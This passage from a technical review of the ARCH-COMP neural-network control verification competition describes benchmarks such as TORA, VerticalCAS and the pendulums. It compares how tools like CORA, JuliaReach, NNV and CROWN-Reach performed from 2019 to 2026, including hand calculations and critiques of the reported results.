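| Cart-pole | 4 | 4 | position and angle 0.2, velocities 0.1 | 0.02 s | 10 s | 500 | not stated | position, angle and angular velocity within ±0.001 from 8 s on |
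| Cruise control | 6 | 4 | lead position 20, ego position 1, speeds 0.2 | 0.1 s | 5 s | 50 | 5 × 20, ReLU | keep a safe distance |
| Attitude control | 6 | 6 | 0.01 each | 0.1 s | 3 s | 30 | 3 × 64, sigmoid | avoid an unsafe box |
| Airplane | 12 | 6 | 1 each | 0.1 s | 2 s | 20 | not stated | sideways position and three angles within ±1 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 6 | 0.8 each | 0.1 s | 5 s | 50 | 3 × 64, sigmoid | bring the altitude to between 0.94 and 1.06 and keep it there |

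No benchmark starts with more than six uncertain dimensions. Both plants with twelve state variables start with six of them at exactly zero. Those six become uncertain later, because the network's outputs differ between starting points and the differences spread through the plant. But a tool that splits the initial set only has to split it along the other six dimensions. A proof for the quadrotor therefore doesn't show that a tool could handle a plant that starts with twelve uncertain dimensions.

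The width of the initial set matters as much as its dimension. Attitude control and the airplane both have six uncertain dimensions, but attitude control starts in a box only 0.01 wide in each variable, while the airplane's box is 1 wide, so its three angles can start anywhere between 0 and 57 degrees. To split the airplane's box into pieces as narrow as the attitude control box, a tool would need 100 parts per dimension, or 100⁶ = 10¹² boxes.

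Cart-pole has 500 control steps, and every other benchmark has between 10 and 50. No benchmark has between 50 and 500 steps, so the suite can't show at how many steps the tools begin to fail. Cart-pole also has a very narrow target of ±0.001, so a tool may fail on it for a reason other than the number of steps.

Most comparisons between benchmarks involve several differences at once. Cruise control and the quadrotor both have 50 steps of 0.1 s, but they differ in state dimension, in how nonlinear the plant is, in the network and in the specification. If a tool needs far longer for the quadrotor, the two results alone can't show which difference is responsible. The navigation task allows the cleanest comparison because it has two controllers of the same size, trained in different ways, and everything else is identical.

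### Pendulums, TORA, unicycle and attitude control

The **single pendulum** is a ball on a rigid, massless beam, with a motor at the pivot. With the benchmark's values filled in, its equation is

θ″ = 2 sin θ + 8T

where θ is the angle from upright and T is the motor's torque. Gravity has the value 1 instead of 9.81, and there is no friction. The pendulum starts 57 to 67 degrees from upright and tends to fall further. The network has half a second to bring it to within 1 rad, or 57 degrees, and must then keep it between there and upright until the end of the first second. It learned this by behaviour cloning, which means that it imitates example commands from a conventional optimal controller.

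The **double pendulum** has a second link and a second motor. Its state consists of two angles and two angular velocities, all starting between 1.0 and 1.3. The links pull on each other, so the equations contain products of squared velocities with sines and cosines of the angle between the links. The two controllers, "less robust" and "more robust", have different control periods, horizons and limits, so their verdicts can't be compared directly. In 2026, the "more robust" controller was the one that violated its specification.

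**TORA** stands for translational oscillations by a rotational actuator. A cart on a spring slides without friction, and inside it a motor turns an arm with a weight at the end. The equations are

x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = −x₁ + 0.1 sin(x₃), x₃′ = x₄, x₄′ = u

where x₁ and x₂ are the cart's position and velocity, and x₃ and x₄ are the arm's angle and angular velocity. Without the sine term, the first two equations are exactly Moore's oscillator from the previous section. The network can influence the cart only through that term, which never exceeds 0.1.

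The arm is the difficult part for JuliaReach. In 2021, Johnson and colleagues reported that the uncertainty in x₃ and x₄ grows quickly in a set-based analysis. According to the equations, if the torque were the same for every state in the set, x₄ would keep its initial width of 0.1 and x₃ would widen by 0.1 every second, reaching 2.1 after 20 s, more than half the permitted range. If the tool does not preserve the link between each state and its torque, x₄ widens too, so the proof depends on how well the tool preserves that link.

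TORA's other two controllers have to bring the cart into a goal region within 5 s. The spring alone moves the cart most of the way there. A hand calculation that ignores the arm's force puts a cart from the middle of the initial set at position 0.206 with velocity −0.854 after 5 s. The goal region covers positions from −0.1 to 0.2 and velocities from −0.9 to −0.6, so the cart would miss it by only 0.006 in position. Proving that the cart reaches the goal is therefore a real test of the tool, but it shows little about how good the controller is.

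All continuous benchmarks also have a discrete-time version for tools that can't handle differential equations. It uses forward Euler integration,

x(k+1) = x(k) + f(x(k)) Δt

which moves the state in a straight line for the length of each time step. For TORA with a time step of 1 s, this produces a very different system. Each step multiplies the size of the cart's oscillation by √2 if the arm exerts no force, so 20 steps multiply it by 1,024. In the continuous version it would not grow at all. OVERT's developers saw their discrete simulations diverge in this way in 2020 and switched to steps of 0.1 s. Even then, the oscillation would grow by a factor of 2.7 over 20 s.

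The **unicycle** is a car model with a position in the plane, a heading and a speed:

x₁′ = x₄ cos(x₃), x₂′ = x₄ sin(x₃), x₃′ = u₂, x₄′ = u₁ + w

The network controls the turning rate and the acceleration. The car starts about 10.5 from the origin and must be close to it after 10 s, with a heading within 0.06 rad (3.4 degrees) of zero and a speed within 0.3 of zero. In JuliaReach's simulations, the car reaches the goal only at the last moment, so the computed sets must still be tight after all 50 steps.

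The unicycle is also the only continuous benchmark with a disturbance, w, which can take any value between −0.0001 and 0.0001. JuliaReach treats w as an unknown constant, so its proof doesn't cover a disturbance that changes during the drive, although at this size the difference is probably small.

**Attitude control** concerns the orientation of a rigid body such as a satellite. Three state variables (ω₁, ω₂, ω₃) give its rotation rate about each axis, and three more (the Rodrigues parameters) give its orientation. The equations multiply these variables together. For example, ω₁ changes at a rate of 0.25(u₀ + ω₂ω₃), where u₀ is a control torque, so rotation about two axes affects rotation about the third. The network learned from a known nonlinear controller and outputs three torques.

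The body must avoid an unsafe box for 3 s. It is inside the box only when all six variables are in their unsafe ranges at the same moment, so a tool can rule out a violation at any given time by showing that one variable is outside its range. This and the tiny initial set make attitude control easier than its six uncertain dimensions suggest. The double pendulum's specification is stricter, because all four of its variables must stay within their limits the whole time.

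### VerticalCAS

VerticalCAS is a closed-loop version of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. It runs in discrete time, and its controller consists of nine networks instead of one. In the benchmark, two aircraft approach each other. The intruder flies level, and the ownship carries VerticalCAS, which gives its pilot an instruction, called an advisory, once a second.

Three numbers describe the encounter. They are the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship (h), the ownship's climb rate (ḣ₀) and the time until the aircraft are no longer horizontally separated (τ). The system also remembers its last advisory. Each second proceeds as follows:

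1. The last advisory determines which of the nine networks runs.
2. That network receives h, ḣ₀ and τ and gives a score to each of the nine possible advisories.
3. The advisory with the highest score becomes the new one.
4. The pilot responds with a vertical acceleration ḧ₀ from a short list that depends on the advisory.
5. The altitude and climb rate change according to h(k+1) = h(k) − ḣ₀(k) − 0.5ḧ₀(k) and ḣ₀(k+1) = ḣ₀(k) + ḧ₀(k), and τ falls by one. (Sasaki and colleagues print τ + 1 in the equation, but their description says that τ decreases, and the 2020 and 2021 reports have a minus sign.)

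The advisories are "clear of conflict", "do not climb", "do not descend" and six instructions to climb or descend at a minimum rate of 1,500 or 2,500 feet per minute. The reports give these rates in feet per second, presumably by mistake, since 1,500 feet per second is faster than sound. After "do not descend", the pilot can accelerate upwards at g/4, 7g/24 or g/3, where g is 32.2 ft/s². After a strengthened advisory only g/3 is possible, and after "clear of conflict" the choices are −g/8, 0 and g/8. If an advisory is repeated and the pilot already complies with it, the pilot doesn't accelerate.

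At the start, the ownship is 129 to 133 ft above the intruder and descending at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 ft/s. For each of the next ten seconds, the vertical distance must be more than 100 ft. A near mid-air collision also requires the aircraft to be within 500 ft horizontally, but the specification ignores this. After ten seconds, the aircraft are still 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation, so a violation is not yet a near mid-air collision.

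The original specification must hold for every acceleration the pilot might choose. The pilot chooses one of three accelerations each second, so there can be up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences for each descent rate. The organisers therefore allow simplified analyses in which the pilot always takes the middle acceleration, or always the worst one, which brings the aircraft closest together. In 2026 CORA and CROWN-Reach analysed both cases, and JuliaReach analysed only the middle one.

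The simplification can change the answer, and a hand calculation shows how. Suppose the networks tell the pilot to stop descending from the first second on, and the ownship starts only 129 ft above the intruder. The table gives the smallest vertical distance, in feet, for each descent rate:

| Initial descent rate | Worst choice (g/4) | Middle choice (7g/24) | Strongest choice (g/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
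| 19.5 ft/s | 106.1 | 108.8 | 111.5 |
| 22.5 ft/s | 97.7 | 102.8 | 105.5 |
| 25.5 ft/s | 88.7 | 94.8 | 99.5 |
| 28.5 ft/s | 79.4 | 85.8 | 91.8 |

The figures in the first two columns match the verdicts of CORA and CROWN-Reach in all eight cases. At 22.5 ft/s, the specification holds for the middle choice but not for the worst one. The original specification covers all choices, so it is false at that rate, although a tool that considers only the middle choice correctly returns "verified".

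At 25.5 and 28.5 ft/s, there are starting states from which even the strongest permitted acceleration doesn't keep the aircraft 100 ft apart. No controller could satisfy the specification at those speeds, so a "falsified" result gives no information about the networks. At 19.5 ft/s, the specification holds for both simplified pilots. This doesn't quite prove that it holds for all pilots, because a pilot who varies the acceleration might reach states in which the networks give different advice.

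In VerticalCAS, as in the 2019 cart-pole, a tool could have to follow several paths if different states in a set led to different advisories. CROWN-Reach bounds the nine scores and checks that the same advisory is chosen for the whole set, so it needs only one path. CORA and JuliaReach have no built-in support for this kind of controller, so their developers wrote separate algorithms for it. The two tools' results on VerticalCAS are therefore weak evidence of how their usual methods perform.

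### What the suite leaves out

In every AINNCS benchmark, the plant's equations are known, and none uses a learned plant model. Engineers who have only measurements of a system may train a second neural network to predict its behaviour, and a tool would then have to bound the errors of both networks.

The controllers receive exact values of the state variables, or simple combinations of them such as the distance between two cars, with no sensor noise. The airplane benchmark has the most inputs, with 12. A controller that works from camera images would have thousands of inputs, and a proof would need a model of what the camera sees in each state.

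All the networks are feedforward, so their output depends only on their current input. A recurrent network also keeps an internal memory between evaluations. A tool would have to treat each memory value as an additional state variable, which could raise the dimension far above twelve. The only memory in the current suite is the last advisory in VerticalCAS.

No specification involves probabilities, so a single starting state that leads to a violation is enough to make the specification false, however unlikely that state is. A requirement such as "the failure rate is below one in a million" would need a probability distribution over the starting states and disturbances, and no benchmark includes one.

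The suite has few systems that switch between modes, although the category's name includes hybrid systems. In 2021, Johnson and colleagues announced plans to add linear plants and plants that combine continuous motion with sudden switches. The competition added spacecraft docking, which has linear equations, the following year. But in 2026 every continuous plant still follows a single set of equations throughout, so the benchmarks don't test the tools on events such as a robot's foot hitting the ground or a vehicle changing gear.

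## Results from participants' own machines, 2019 to 2022

In the first four editions, each team ran its own tool on its own computer and reported the results. In 2022, for example, POLAR's developers used an Apple M1 with 8 GB of memory, while NNV's used a 12-core AMD processor with 64 GB. The teams also worked in different programming languages and chose their own settings. Any of these differences could explain a gap in running times, so the times don't show which tool was faster. Johnson and colleagues gave the lack of shared hardware as one reason for not ranking the tools in 2021.

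If a tool's method and code are correct, a proof produced on an old laptop is as valid as one produced on a server, so these editions can show that a proof exists for a given instance. However, the teams often changed an instance before solving it, by shrinking the initial set, retraining the network or approximating the plant. The proof then covers only the changed version.

### 2019: NNV, Sherlock and Verisig

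Sherlock replaces the network with a polynomial that closely approximates it on the current set of states. It bounds the approximation error by combining a local search with mixed-integer linear programming, an exact optimisation method. Flow* then computes the states the plant can reach under the polynomial plus that error. For TORA, a degree-2 polynomial was enough, with an error of at most 0.06.

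Verisig turns the network into differential equations. The sigmoid function σ satisfies σ′ = σ(1 − σ), so a tool can evaluate a neuron by following this equation for a certain time. Flow* can then treat the network and the plant as a single hybrid system. The method works for sigmoid and tanh networks but not for ReLU networks.

The table summarises the results that Manzanas Lopez and colleagues published in 2019:

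| Problem | NNV | Sherlock | Verisig |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | sets computed, no verdict stated | verified for lead car positions 90 to 91, under 4 s | verified for part of the initial set, with a substitute network |
| Cart-pole (old version) | unsupported controller | no result | verified for 0.5 s and part of the initial set, with a substitute network |
| Sherlock-Benchmark-7 | out of memory | verified, 41 s | no result |
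| TORA | sets computed, no verdict stated | verified, 19.2 s | no result |
| Unicycle | two control outputs unsupported | verified, 329 s | no result |

Sherlock's last three results were the only stated proofs for a complete original problem. On cruise control, its team showed the sets for one-twentieth of the lead car's starting range and said the tool could verify the rest piece by piece.

The benchmark networks used ReLU, so Verisig's developers trained tanh networks to replace them. Their cruise control proof covered a box with 1/640 of the original's volume. Their cart-pole proof covered 1/100 of the initial set, and they split that portion into 100 smaller boxes. Verifying half a second of motion took 947 s per box on average, or about 26 hours for all 100. At that rate, the whole initial set would have taken about 110 days on one machine.

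NNV's memory failure came from its plant analysis, in which CORA kept splitting the set to reduce its error, apparently without end.

### 2020: proofs about substitute systems

Only NNV returned in 2020. The three new tools were OVERT, ReachNN* and VenMAS, and most of their proofs were for a different system from the one in the benchmark.

OVERT encloses each curved function in the plant's equations between bounds made of straight pieces. It then passes the plant and the ReLU network to a mixed-integer solver, which handles several time steps at once. OVERT works only in discrete time, so its developers discretized the plants with Euler integration.

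ReachNN* approximates the whole network with a Bernstein polynomial, which it builds from the network's values at a grid of points. To bound the approximation error, it divides the state space into small cells, which a graphics processor can check in parallel. It then passes the polynomial and the error bound to Flow*. If the error is too large, ReachNN* can train a new network that imitates the original but is less steep.

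VenMAS encodes the closed loop over many steps as one mixed-integer linear program, a list of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The program has a solution exactly when the system can violate the specification from some starting state, so VenMAS doesn't compute a reachable set. It works in discrete time. It can't represent curved functions, so its developers trained small neural networks to approximate terms such as sines.

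Johnson and colleagues reported these results for 2020:

| Problem | NNV | OVERT | ReachNN* | VenMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | unknown | sets for 3.5 s, specification not checked, 377 s | verified with a substitute network, 529 s | verified for a discretised plant, 29 s |
| TORA, ReLU | unknown, 230 s | sets for 1.6 s of a discretised plant, 10 h | verified with a substitute network, 1,226 s | verified for an approximated plant, 35 s |
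| TORA, other controllers | unknown for smaller initial sets, 221 s and 32 s | no result | ReLU with tanh output verified, 1,583 s | unsupported activation functions |
| Unicycle | out of memory | sets for 2.1 s of a discretised plant, 17 h 45 min | two control outputs unsupported | goal reached after 24 steps with an approximated plant, 37 s |
| VerticalCAS | reported unsafe at all four descent rates, 1 to 2 s | no result | discrete time unsupported | decided at all four rates, 1.3 to 4.2 s each |
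| Single pendulum | falsified, 66 s | falsified, 70 s | no result | falsified, 0.27 s |
| Double pendulum | unknown, 28 s and 14 s | no result | no result | no result, plant too nonlinear |

No tool decided the airplane, and ReachNN* ran out of memory on it.

ReachNN* needed its substitute networks because the original ones gave very large reachable sets. On the cruise control benchmark, it could not verify even ten control steps with the original network. A proof for the substitute network doesn't apply to the original, although an engineer who is free to choose the controller could use the substitute.

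For VenMAS, the main doubt is whether the approximated plant behaves like the real one. On TORA, for example, a hand calculation shows that no controller could satisfy the specification with an Euler time step of 1 s. The point (x₁, x₂), the cart's position and velocity, starts at least 0.85 from the origin. As noted earlier, each 1 s step multiplies this distance by √2, and the arm can reduce it by at most 0.1 per step. After five steps the distance is at least 3.6, but no point in the permitted square is more than 2.83 from the origin. VenMAS's proof must therefore be for a different version of the plant, presumably one with a shorter time step, though Johnson and colleagues don't state the time step.

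The unicycle results raise a similar doubt, because the approximated car seems to behave quite differently from the original. VenMAS proved that the car is in the goal region after 24 steps from every starting state, and that from some starting states it has not reached the region by step 15. For steps 16 to 23, VenMAS hit its limit of 1,800 s, the only timeouts in the results of these four editions. If each step lasted 0.2 s, as in the benchmark, the car would reach the goal after 4.8 s. In JuliaReach's simulations of the original plant, the car arrives only just before the 10 s are over.

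OVERT's results provide some evidence about wrapping. Its developers compared drawing a new box after every time step with drawing one only occasionally. On the single pendulum, drawing four boxes over 40 steps gave much tighter sets than drawing 40. On the unicycle, the difference was small.

### VerticalCAS with every pilot choice

VenMAS was the only tool in these four editions to solve VerticalCAS with all the accelerations that the pilot may choose. Its method needed no approximation here because the plant has linear, discrete-time dynamics and all nine networks use ReLU.

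At an initial descent rate of 19.5 ft/s, VenMAS proved that the aircraft stay more than 100 ft apart for all ten seconds. The proof covers pilots who vary their acceleration, whom the two simplified analyses leave out. VenMAS found counterexamples at the other three rates. At 22.5 ft/s, for instance, the vertical distance falls to 97.7 ft, which matches the earlier hand calculation.

NNV's team had reported the opposite verdict at 19.5 ft/s. They analysed one pilot who chooses the worst acceleration and one who chooses the middle acceleration, and called the system unsafe at all four rates for both. VenMAS's proof covers both pilots, so the two results can't both be right. Johnson and colleagues published them in the same report without comment, and NNV's verdicts were the same in 2021. In 2022, NNV's team reported that the specification holds at 19.5 ft/s for both pilots and at 22.5 ft/s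 for the middle one, which agrees with CORA's results. Three of NNV's eight earlier verdicts were therefore wrong. Its developers may have taken an over-approximation that touched the unsafe region as proof of a violation, but neither report gives a reason.

The error also shows that rerunning a team's code can confirm that it gives the reported answer, but not that the answer is correct. The competition made such checks in 2019, when the organisers had all results independently repeated, and in 2020, when the evaluation rated each tool's submission as a pass or a fail.

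### 2021 and 2022: JuliaReach, CORA and POLAR

The 2021 entrants were JuliaReach (new that year), NNV and Verisig (back after skipping a year). Johnson and colleagues reported that JuliaReach was the first tool to verify or falsify all seven benchmarks. It verified cruise control in half a second, the unicycle in 100 s and TORA with the ReLU controller in 34 minutes. It falsified the airplane, the single pendulum (half a second), the double pendulum (46 s and 40 s for its two controllers) and VerticalCAS (1 s). For VerticalCAS, it used simulations with the middle acceleration.

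NNV proved cruise control in 2021, which it had not managed the year before. Its developers also tried two kinds of sets for the plant, zonotopes and polynomial zonotopes, but this changed no verdict on the other benchmarks. NNV ran out of memory on the unicycle with both kinds. Verisig still did not support ReLU, so it could handle only two of the benchmarks. It verified a tanh version of cruise control from a reduced initial set. It also computed tight sets for TORA with the sigmoid controller, but the report gives no explicit verdict for that case. Neither team's results included running times.

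CORA and POLAR joined in 2022, and Verisig left. POLAR, the forerunner of POLAR-Express, likewise carries Taylor models through the network layer by layer. A ReLU neuron has no ordinary Taylor polynomial at its kink, so POLAR uses a Bernstein polynomial there. Each Bernstein polynomial approximates one neuron and has one variable, whereas ReachNN* needed a polynomial in all the network's inputs.

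The table shows the results that Manzanas Lopez and colleagues reported for 2022. If the tool split the initial set, "Boxes" gives the number of pieces.

| Instance | CORA | JuliaReach | NNV | POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | verified, 2.6 s | verified, under 1 s | verified, 18.6 s | verified, 1.9 s |
| TORA, ReLU | verified, 11.4 s | verified, 34 min, 240 boxes | not verified | verified, 502 s, 36 boxes |
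| TORA, sigmoid | verified, 11.4 s | verified, 7 s | not verified | verified, 0.39 s |
| TORA, ReLU with tanh output | verified, 12.4 s | verified, 2 s | verified, 77 min, 768 boxes | verified, 0.14 s |
| Unicycle | verified, 3.9 s | verified, 93 s, 24 boxes | not verified | verified, 4.8 s |
| VerticalCAS | 3 of 8 cases verified, 5 falsified | 2 of 4 cases falsified, 2 safe in simulation, 1 s | 3 of 8 cases verified, 5 falsified | unsupported plant |
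| Single pendulum | falsified, 1.0 s | falsified, 0.5 s | falsified, 1.5 s | falsified, 0.10 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust | falsified, 0.80 s | falsified, 11 s | falsified, 23.4 s | falsified, 0.51 s |
| Double pendulum, more robust | falsified, 0.58 s | falsified, 2 s | falsified, 23.2 s | falsified, 0.24 s |
| Attitude control | verified, 1.6 s | verified, 3 s | not verified | verified, 10.5 s |

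All four tools falsified the airplane benchmark, and CORA and POLAR verified the quadrotor. No tool verified spacecraft docking for the whole initial set.

### TORA, the unicycle and the double pendulum over the years

On **TORA** with the ReLU controller, the main change over the four editions was in the number of tools that could solve the problem. Sherlock proved it in 2019, in 19.2 s on a laptop-class machine with 8 GB of memory, but did not take part after that year. No tool proved the original problem in 2020. JuliaReach did in 2021, but had to split the initial set into 240 boxes. By 2022 three tools had a proof. The fastest that year took 11.4 s, and CORA's needed no splitting.

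The specification also became easier to satisfy after Sherlock's proof. In 2019 the state had to stay within ±1, and since 2020 the limit has been ±2. The 2019 definition describes the allowed region as a three-dimensional box, but the plant has four state variables, so it's unclear whether the ±1 limit applied to all four.

The **unicycle** has a similar history, but the running time fell more. Sherlock took 329 s in 2019, no tool proved the original problem in 2020, and JuliaReach took 100 s in 2021. In 2022 CORA and POLAR took 3.9 s and 4.8 s, both without splitting. Sherlock had spent 97% of its time in Flow*, which handled the plant, so a faster network analysis would hardly have helped. It would have helped a lot on TORA, where Sherlock had spent 88% of its time on the network.

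NNV proved neither of these two problems in any edition for which its team stated a verdict.

No tool reached a verdict on the **double pendulum** in 2020, one did in 2021, and all four did in 2022. This progress required the least of the three, though it looks the clearest. Both controllers violated the specification as it stood then, and one starting state is enough to prove a violation. JuliaReach started from a corner of the initial set and found violations within five control steps for one controller and seven for the other. CORA found them by random simulation alone, in under a second. For the previous two years, NNV had followed the entire initial set, and the sets it computed became too large to give a verdict. In 2022 its developers started from a smaller set, and NNV found violations for both controllers.

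### Where the improvement in 2022 came from

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues claimed in 2022 that their results significantly outperformed those of every earlier year. They put the success rate at 60% for 2021 and 75% for 2022, without explaining how they counted. A simple count of the benchmarks on which each tool reported a result comes close to these figures:

| Tool | 2021, seven benchmarks | 2022, same seven | 2022, three new ones |
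|---|---|---|---|
| JuliaReach | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| NNV | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Verisig | 2 | did not enter | did not enter |
| CORA | did not enter | 7 | 2 |
| POLAR | did not enter | 6 | 2 |
| All tools | 12 of 21 (57%) | 26 of 28 (93%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |

For all of 2022, this gives 31 of 40, or 78%. Excluding NNV's partial success on TORA, where it verified one of three controllers, the result is 30 of 40, or 75%. The 2021 count is generous because it includes NNV's partly wrong verdicts on VerticalCAS and Verisig's cruise control proof, which used a substitute network.

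The overall rate rose because the entrants changed. JuliaReach and NNV together solved 10 of 14 in 2021 and 14 of 20 in 2022, about 70% both times. CORA and POLAR, which replaced Verisig, solved 17 of 20, whereas Verisig had solved 2 of 7. The new tools also did things the returning ones could not, such as proving the quadrotor and verifying the unicycle without splitting.

The returning tools' results changed mostly because of better settings and strategies. NNV gained results on three of the seven old benchmarks. It falsified the double pendulum and the airplane by starting from a smaller set, as JuliaReach had done the year before, and it verified one TORA controller by splitting the initial set into 768 boxes. NNV's team had also moved from an Intel machine to a faster AMD one since 2020, which may have made the 77-minute TORA run more practical. JuliaReach's printed settings and verdicts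 for TORA and the unicycle were the same in both years.

Changes to the problems explain very little of the rise from 2021 to 2022. The printed specifications and initial sets of the old benchmarks stayed the same, except that the goal for TORA's other two controllers was first printed in 2022. Smaller initial sets don't inflate the count either, because a counterexample from a smaller set is also a counterexample for the full one, and the count leaves out JuliaReach's proofs for reduced versions of the quadrotor and spacecraft docking.

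The claim to have outperformed every earlier year is thus correct for the number of problems solved and the number of tools that could solve them. But proofs for the full initial set had existed since 2019 for the unicycle and TORA.

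## Results on shared hardware, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 the organisers stopped collecting running times from the teams' own computers. Each team now submits its tool as a Docker image, which packages a program with all the software it needs. One server runs and evaluates every submission automatically, so developers see their results at once. *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) lists a server with a 64-core AMD EPYC 7742 processor and 995 GB of memory, and Sasaki and colleagues give the same specification for 2026.

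### What the server makes comparable

Because the hardware is the same every year, a tool's times can be compared across editions. CROWN-Reach's times show how much they vary by chance, because its developers have reported the same splits of the initial set since 2024. Its proof for the double pendulum with the less robust controller took 68.5 s in 2024, 66.7 s in 2025 and 67.3 s in 2026. Short runs vary more, as with TORA's controller with ReLU neurons and a tanh output, where the times were 5.8, 7.5 and 5.9 s. A difference of 30% between two runs of a few seconds may therefore be due to chance.

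Comparing two tools is harder, even in the same year. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues caution that programming languages differ in efficiency. CORA and NNV, for instance, are written in MATLAB, and JuliaReach in Julia. CROWN-Reach also analyses boxes in parallel, whereas JuliaReach analysed its 240 boxes for TORA one after another, which can make a very large difference to running time on a machine with 64 cores.

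The times don't all cover the same work. CORA first runs random simulations to look for a counterexample, and attempts a proof only if it finds none. On the unicycle in 2023, the simulations took 5.7 s of the 12.7 s total. For the double pendulum with the more robust controller, JuliaReach's developers already know which corner of the initial set violates the specification, and they start the tool there. JuliaReach's time of 0.4 s in 2026 doesn't include finding that corner.

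The times also exclude the work of choosing settings. In 2023 Manzanas Lopez and colleagues wrote that developers of state-of-the-art tools must tune them by hand and write known counterexamples into the code, which takes time and expert knowledge. CORA's automatic search removes the need to prepare counterexamples, but the tool still needs tuning.

Which tool is faster can also depend on the controller. For TORA's ReLU controller in 2023, NNV took 22 s and JuliaReach 1,491 s. For the sigmoid controller, with the same plant and server, NNV took 4,074 s and JuliaReach 5 s. Much of the difference comes from splitting the initial set, which JuliaReach had to do for the ReLU controller and NNV for the sigmoid one.

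### 2023: three tools and ten familiar problems

CORA, JuliaReach and NNV returned in 2023, but POLAR did not. The ten benchmarks and their specifications were the same as in 2022. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues reported a success rate of 78.3%, up from 75%.

The simple count from the previous section gives a similar figure. The three tools reported a result on 23 of 30 combinations of tool and benchmark, or 77%, up from 22 in 2022, not counting NNV's partial success on TORA that year. The only gain by this measure came from NNV, which completed TORA by verifying the two controllers it had missed.

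NNV's developers attribute the proofs to reducing the over-approximation of the plant's states across control steps and adding a faster but coarser method for the network. The coarser method can only have made the sets larger, so the improvement on the plant side probably made the proofs possible.

NNV had run out of memory on the unicycle benchmark in 2020 and 2021. On the server, with 995 GB available, it still couldn't prove the specification. Its team now attributed the failure to the conservativeness of its methods, which computed sets that were too large, and to the complexity of the benchmarks.

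### 2024: new tools and harder proofs

The results changed most in 2024. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) lists five tools, including the newcomers CROWN-Reach and GoTube.

The changed pendulum problems described earlier also date from this edition. Two instances that the tools had falsified in 2023 now needed a proof for the whole initial set. The extra cost is clear from JuliaReach's times:

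| Problem | 2023, old version | 2024, new version |
|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | falsified, 0.5 s, one starting state | verified, 14 s, 12 boxes |
| Double pendulum, less robust | falsified, 5.3 s, one starting state | verified, 1,520 s, 72 boxes |

On the same double pendulum problem, CORA's result went from "falsified" in 2023 to "unknown" in 2024, when it attempted a much harder task.

CROWN-Reach decided 21 of the 23 current instances in its first year. Docking and cart-pole were the only exceptions.

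GoTube decided 22, including cart-pole, but its verdicts are weaker because they are statistical. It starts from a ball of initial states and solves optimisation problems to find a tube around all the trajectories. Its developers say it avoids the wrapping effect because it doesn't accumulate over-approximation errors between time steps. But the tube is guaranteed only with a chosen level of confidence, which was 90% in the competition.

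GoTube returned "verified" for 15 instances on their full initial sets. If each tube had a 10% chance of missing some trajectories, we would expect one or two of the 15 to do so. The verdict for such a tube could still be correct, but it would not be a proof. For several benchmarks, GoTube computed the tube only at separate points in time, so it could miss a brief violation between them. GoTube and CROWN-Reach gave the same verdict on all 21 instances that both tools decided. GoTube has not taken part since.

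Manzanas Lopez and colleagues also report speed-ups of up to an order of magnitude in the 2024 edition, citing JuliaReach on TORA with the ReLU controller and NNV on TORA with the other two controllers. JuliaReach's time fell from 1,491 to 184 s, a factor of eight.

The server did not cause JuliaReach's speed-up. Both years used 240 boxes, but from 2023 to 2024 the error tolerance rose from 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.03, and the order of the polynomials fell from 8 to 3 in time and from 3 to 1 in the state variables. Much of the speed-up therefore probably came from finding out that far less precision was enough for the proof.

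JuliaReach's time for attitude control rose from 1.0 to 4.5 s even though its settings were looser too, so changes to the software must also have had an effect.

NNV's times on TORA's other two controllers kept falling, from 36 and 68 minutes in 2023 to 64 and 118 seconds in 2025.

### 2025 and 2026: faster proofs, almost no new ones

In 2025, immrax joined, GoTube left, and the benchmarks stayed the same. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that the returning tools verified only one more instance than in 2024. CORA proved the navigation task with the standard controller, which CROWN-Reach had already proved in 2024. CORA became faster after its developers tuned its parameters. For example, its time on TORA's controller with tanh output fell from 12.4 to 3.2 s.

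NNV did not take part in 2026, which left four tools. The main change was in JuliaReach's speed, because its developers had rewritten much of the code for Taylor models. The table gives its times in seconds. The number of boxes and all the printed settings for these problems were the same in all three years.

| JuliaReach | Boxes | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, ReLU | 240 | 184 | 232 | 66 |
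| Double pendulum, less robust | 72 | 1,520 | 2,399 | 825 |
| Unicycle | 21 | 37 | 16 | 7.1 |
| Single pendulum | 12 | 14 | 11 | 4.1 |
| Cruise control | 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Attitude control | 1 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 7.2 |

From 2025 to 2026, verification of TORA became 3.5 times as fast, and the time for the double pendulum fell from 40 to 14 minutes. But both had been unusually slow in 2025. Sasaki and colleagues explain that updates to the Julia compiler had slowed the old code considerably, which was one reason for the rewrite. Compared with 2024, TORA was 2.8 times as fast in 2026, and the double pendulum was 1.8 times as fast. Attitude control became slower in both 2025 and 2026.

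None of this changed a verdict. With the same settings, faster code should produce much the same sets. It can turn an "unknown" into a proof only if developers use the saved time for smaller boxes or more precise settings.

### The 2026 results

The matrix combines the four tools' results from Sasaki and colleagues. A tick means verified, a cross means falsified, a question mark means unknown and a dash means no result. Times are in seconds. A time in brackets is for a proof that covers only a smaller initial set, so the instance counts as undecided for that tool. The immrax results are for networks that act continuously instead of at fixed intervals.

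| Instance | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | ✓ 3.2 | ✓ 2.9 | ✓ 0.12 | ✓ 0.49 |
| TORA, ReLU | ✓ 9.0 | ✓ 2.9 | – | ✓ 66 |
| TORA, sigmoid | ✓ 4.7 | ✓ 7.1 | ✓ 0.04 | ✓ 0.15 |
| TORA, ReLU with tanh output | ✓ 2.4 | ✓ 5.9 | ✓ 0.04 | ✓ 0.12 |
| Unicycle | ✓ 8.0 | ✓ 10.5 | – | ✓ 7.1 |
| Single pendulum | ✓ 4.1 | ✓ 0.65 | ✗ 0.03 | ✓ 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, less robust | ? 5.6 | ✓ 67 | – | ✓ 825 |
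| Double pendulum, more robust | ✗ 5.6 | ✗ 1.2 | – | ✗ 0.39 |
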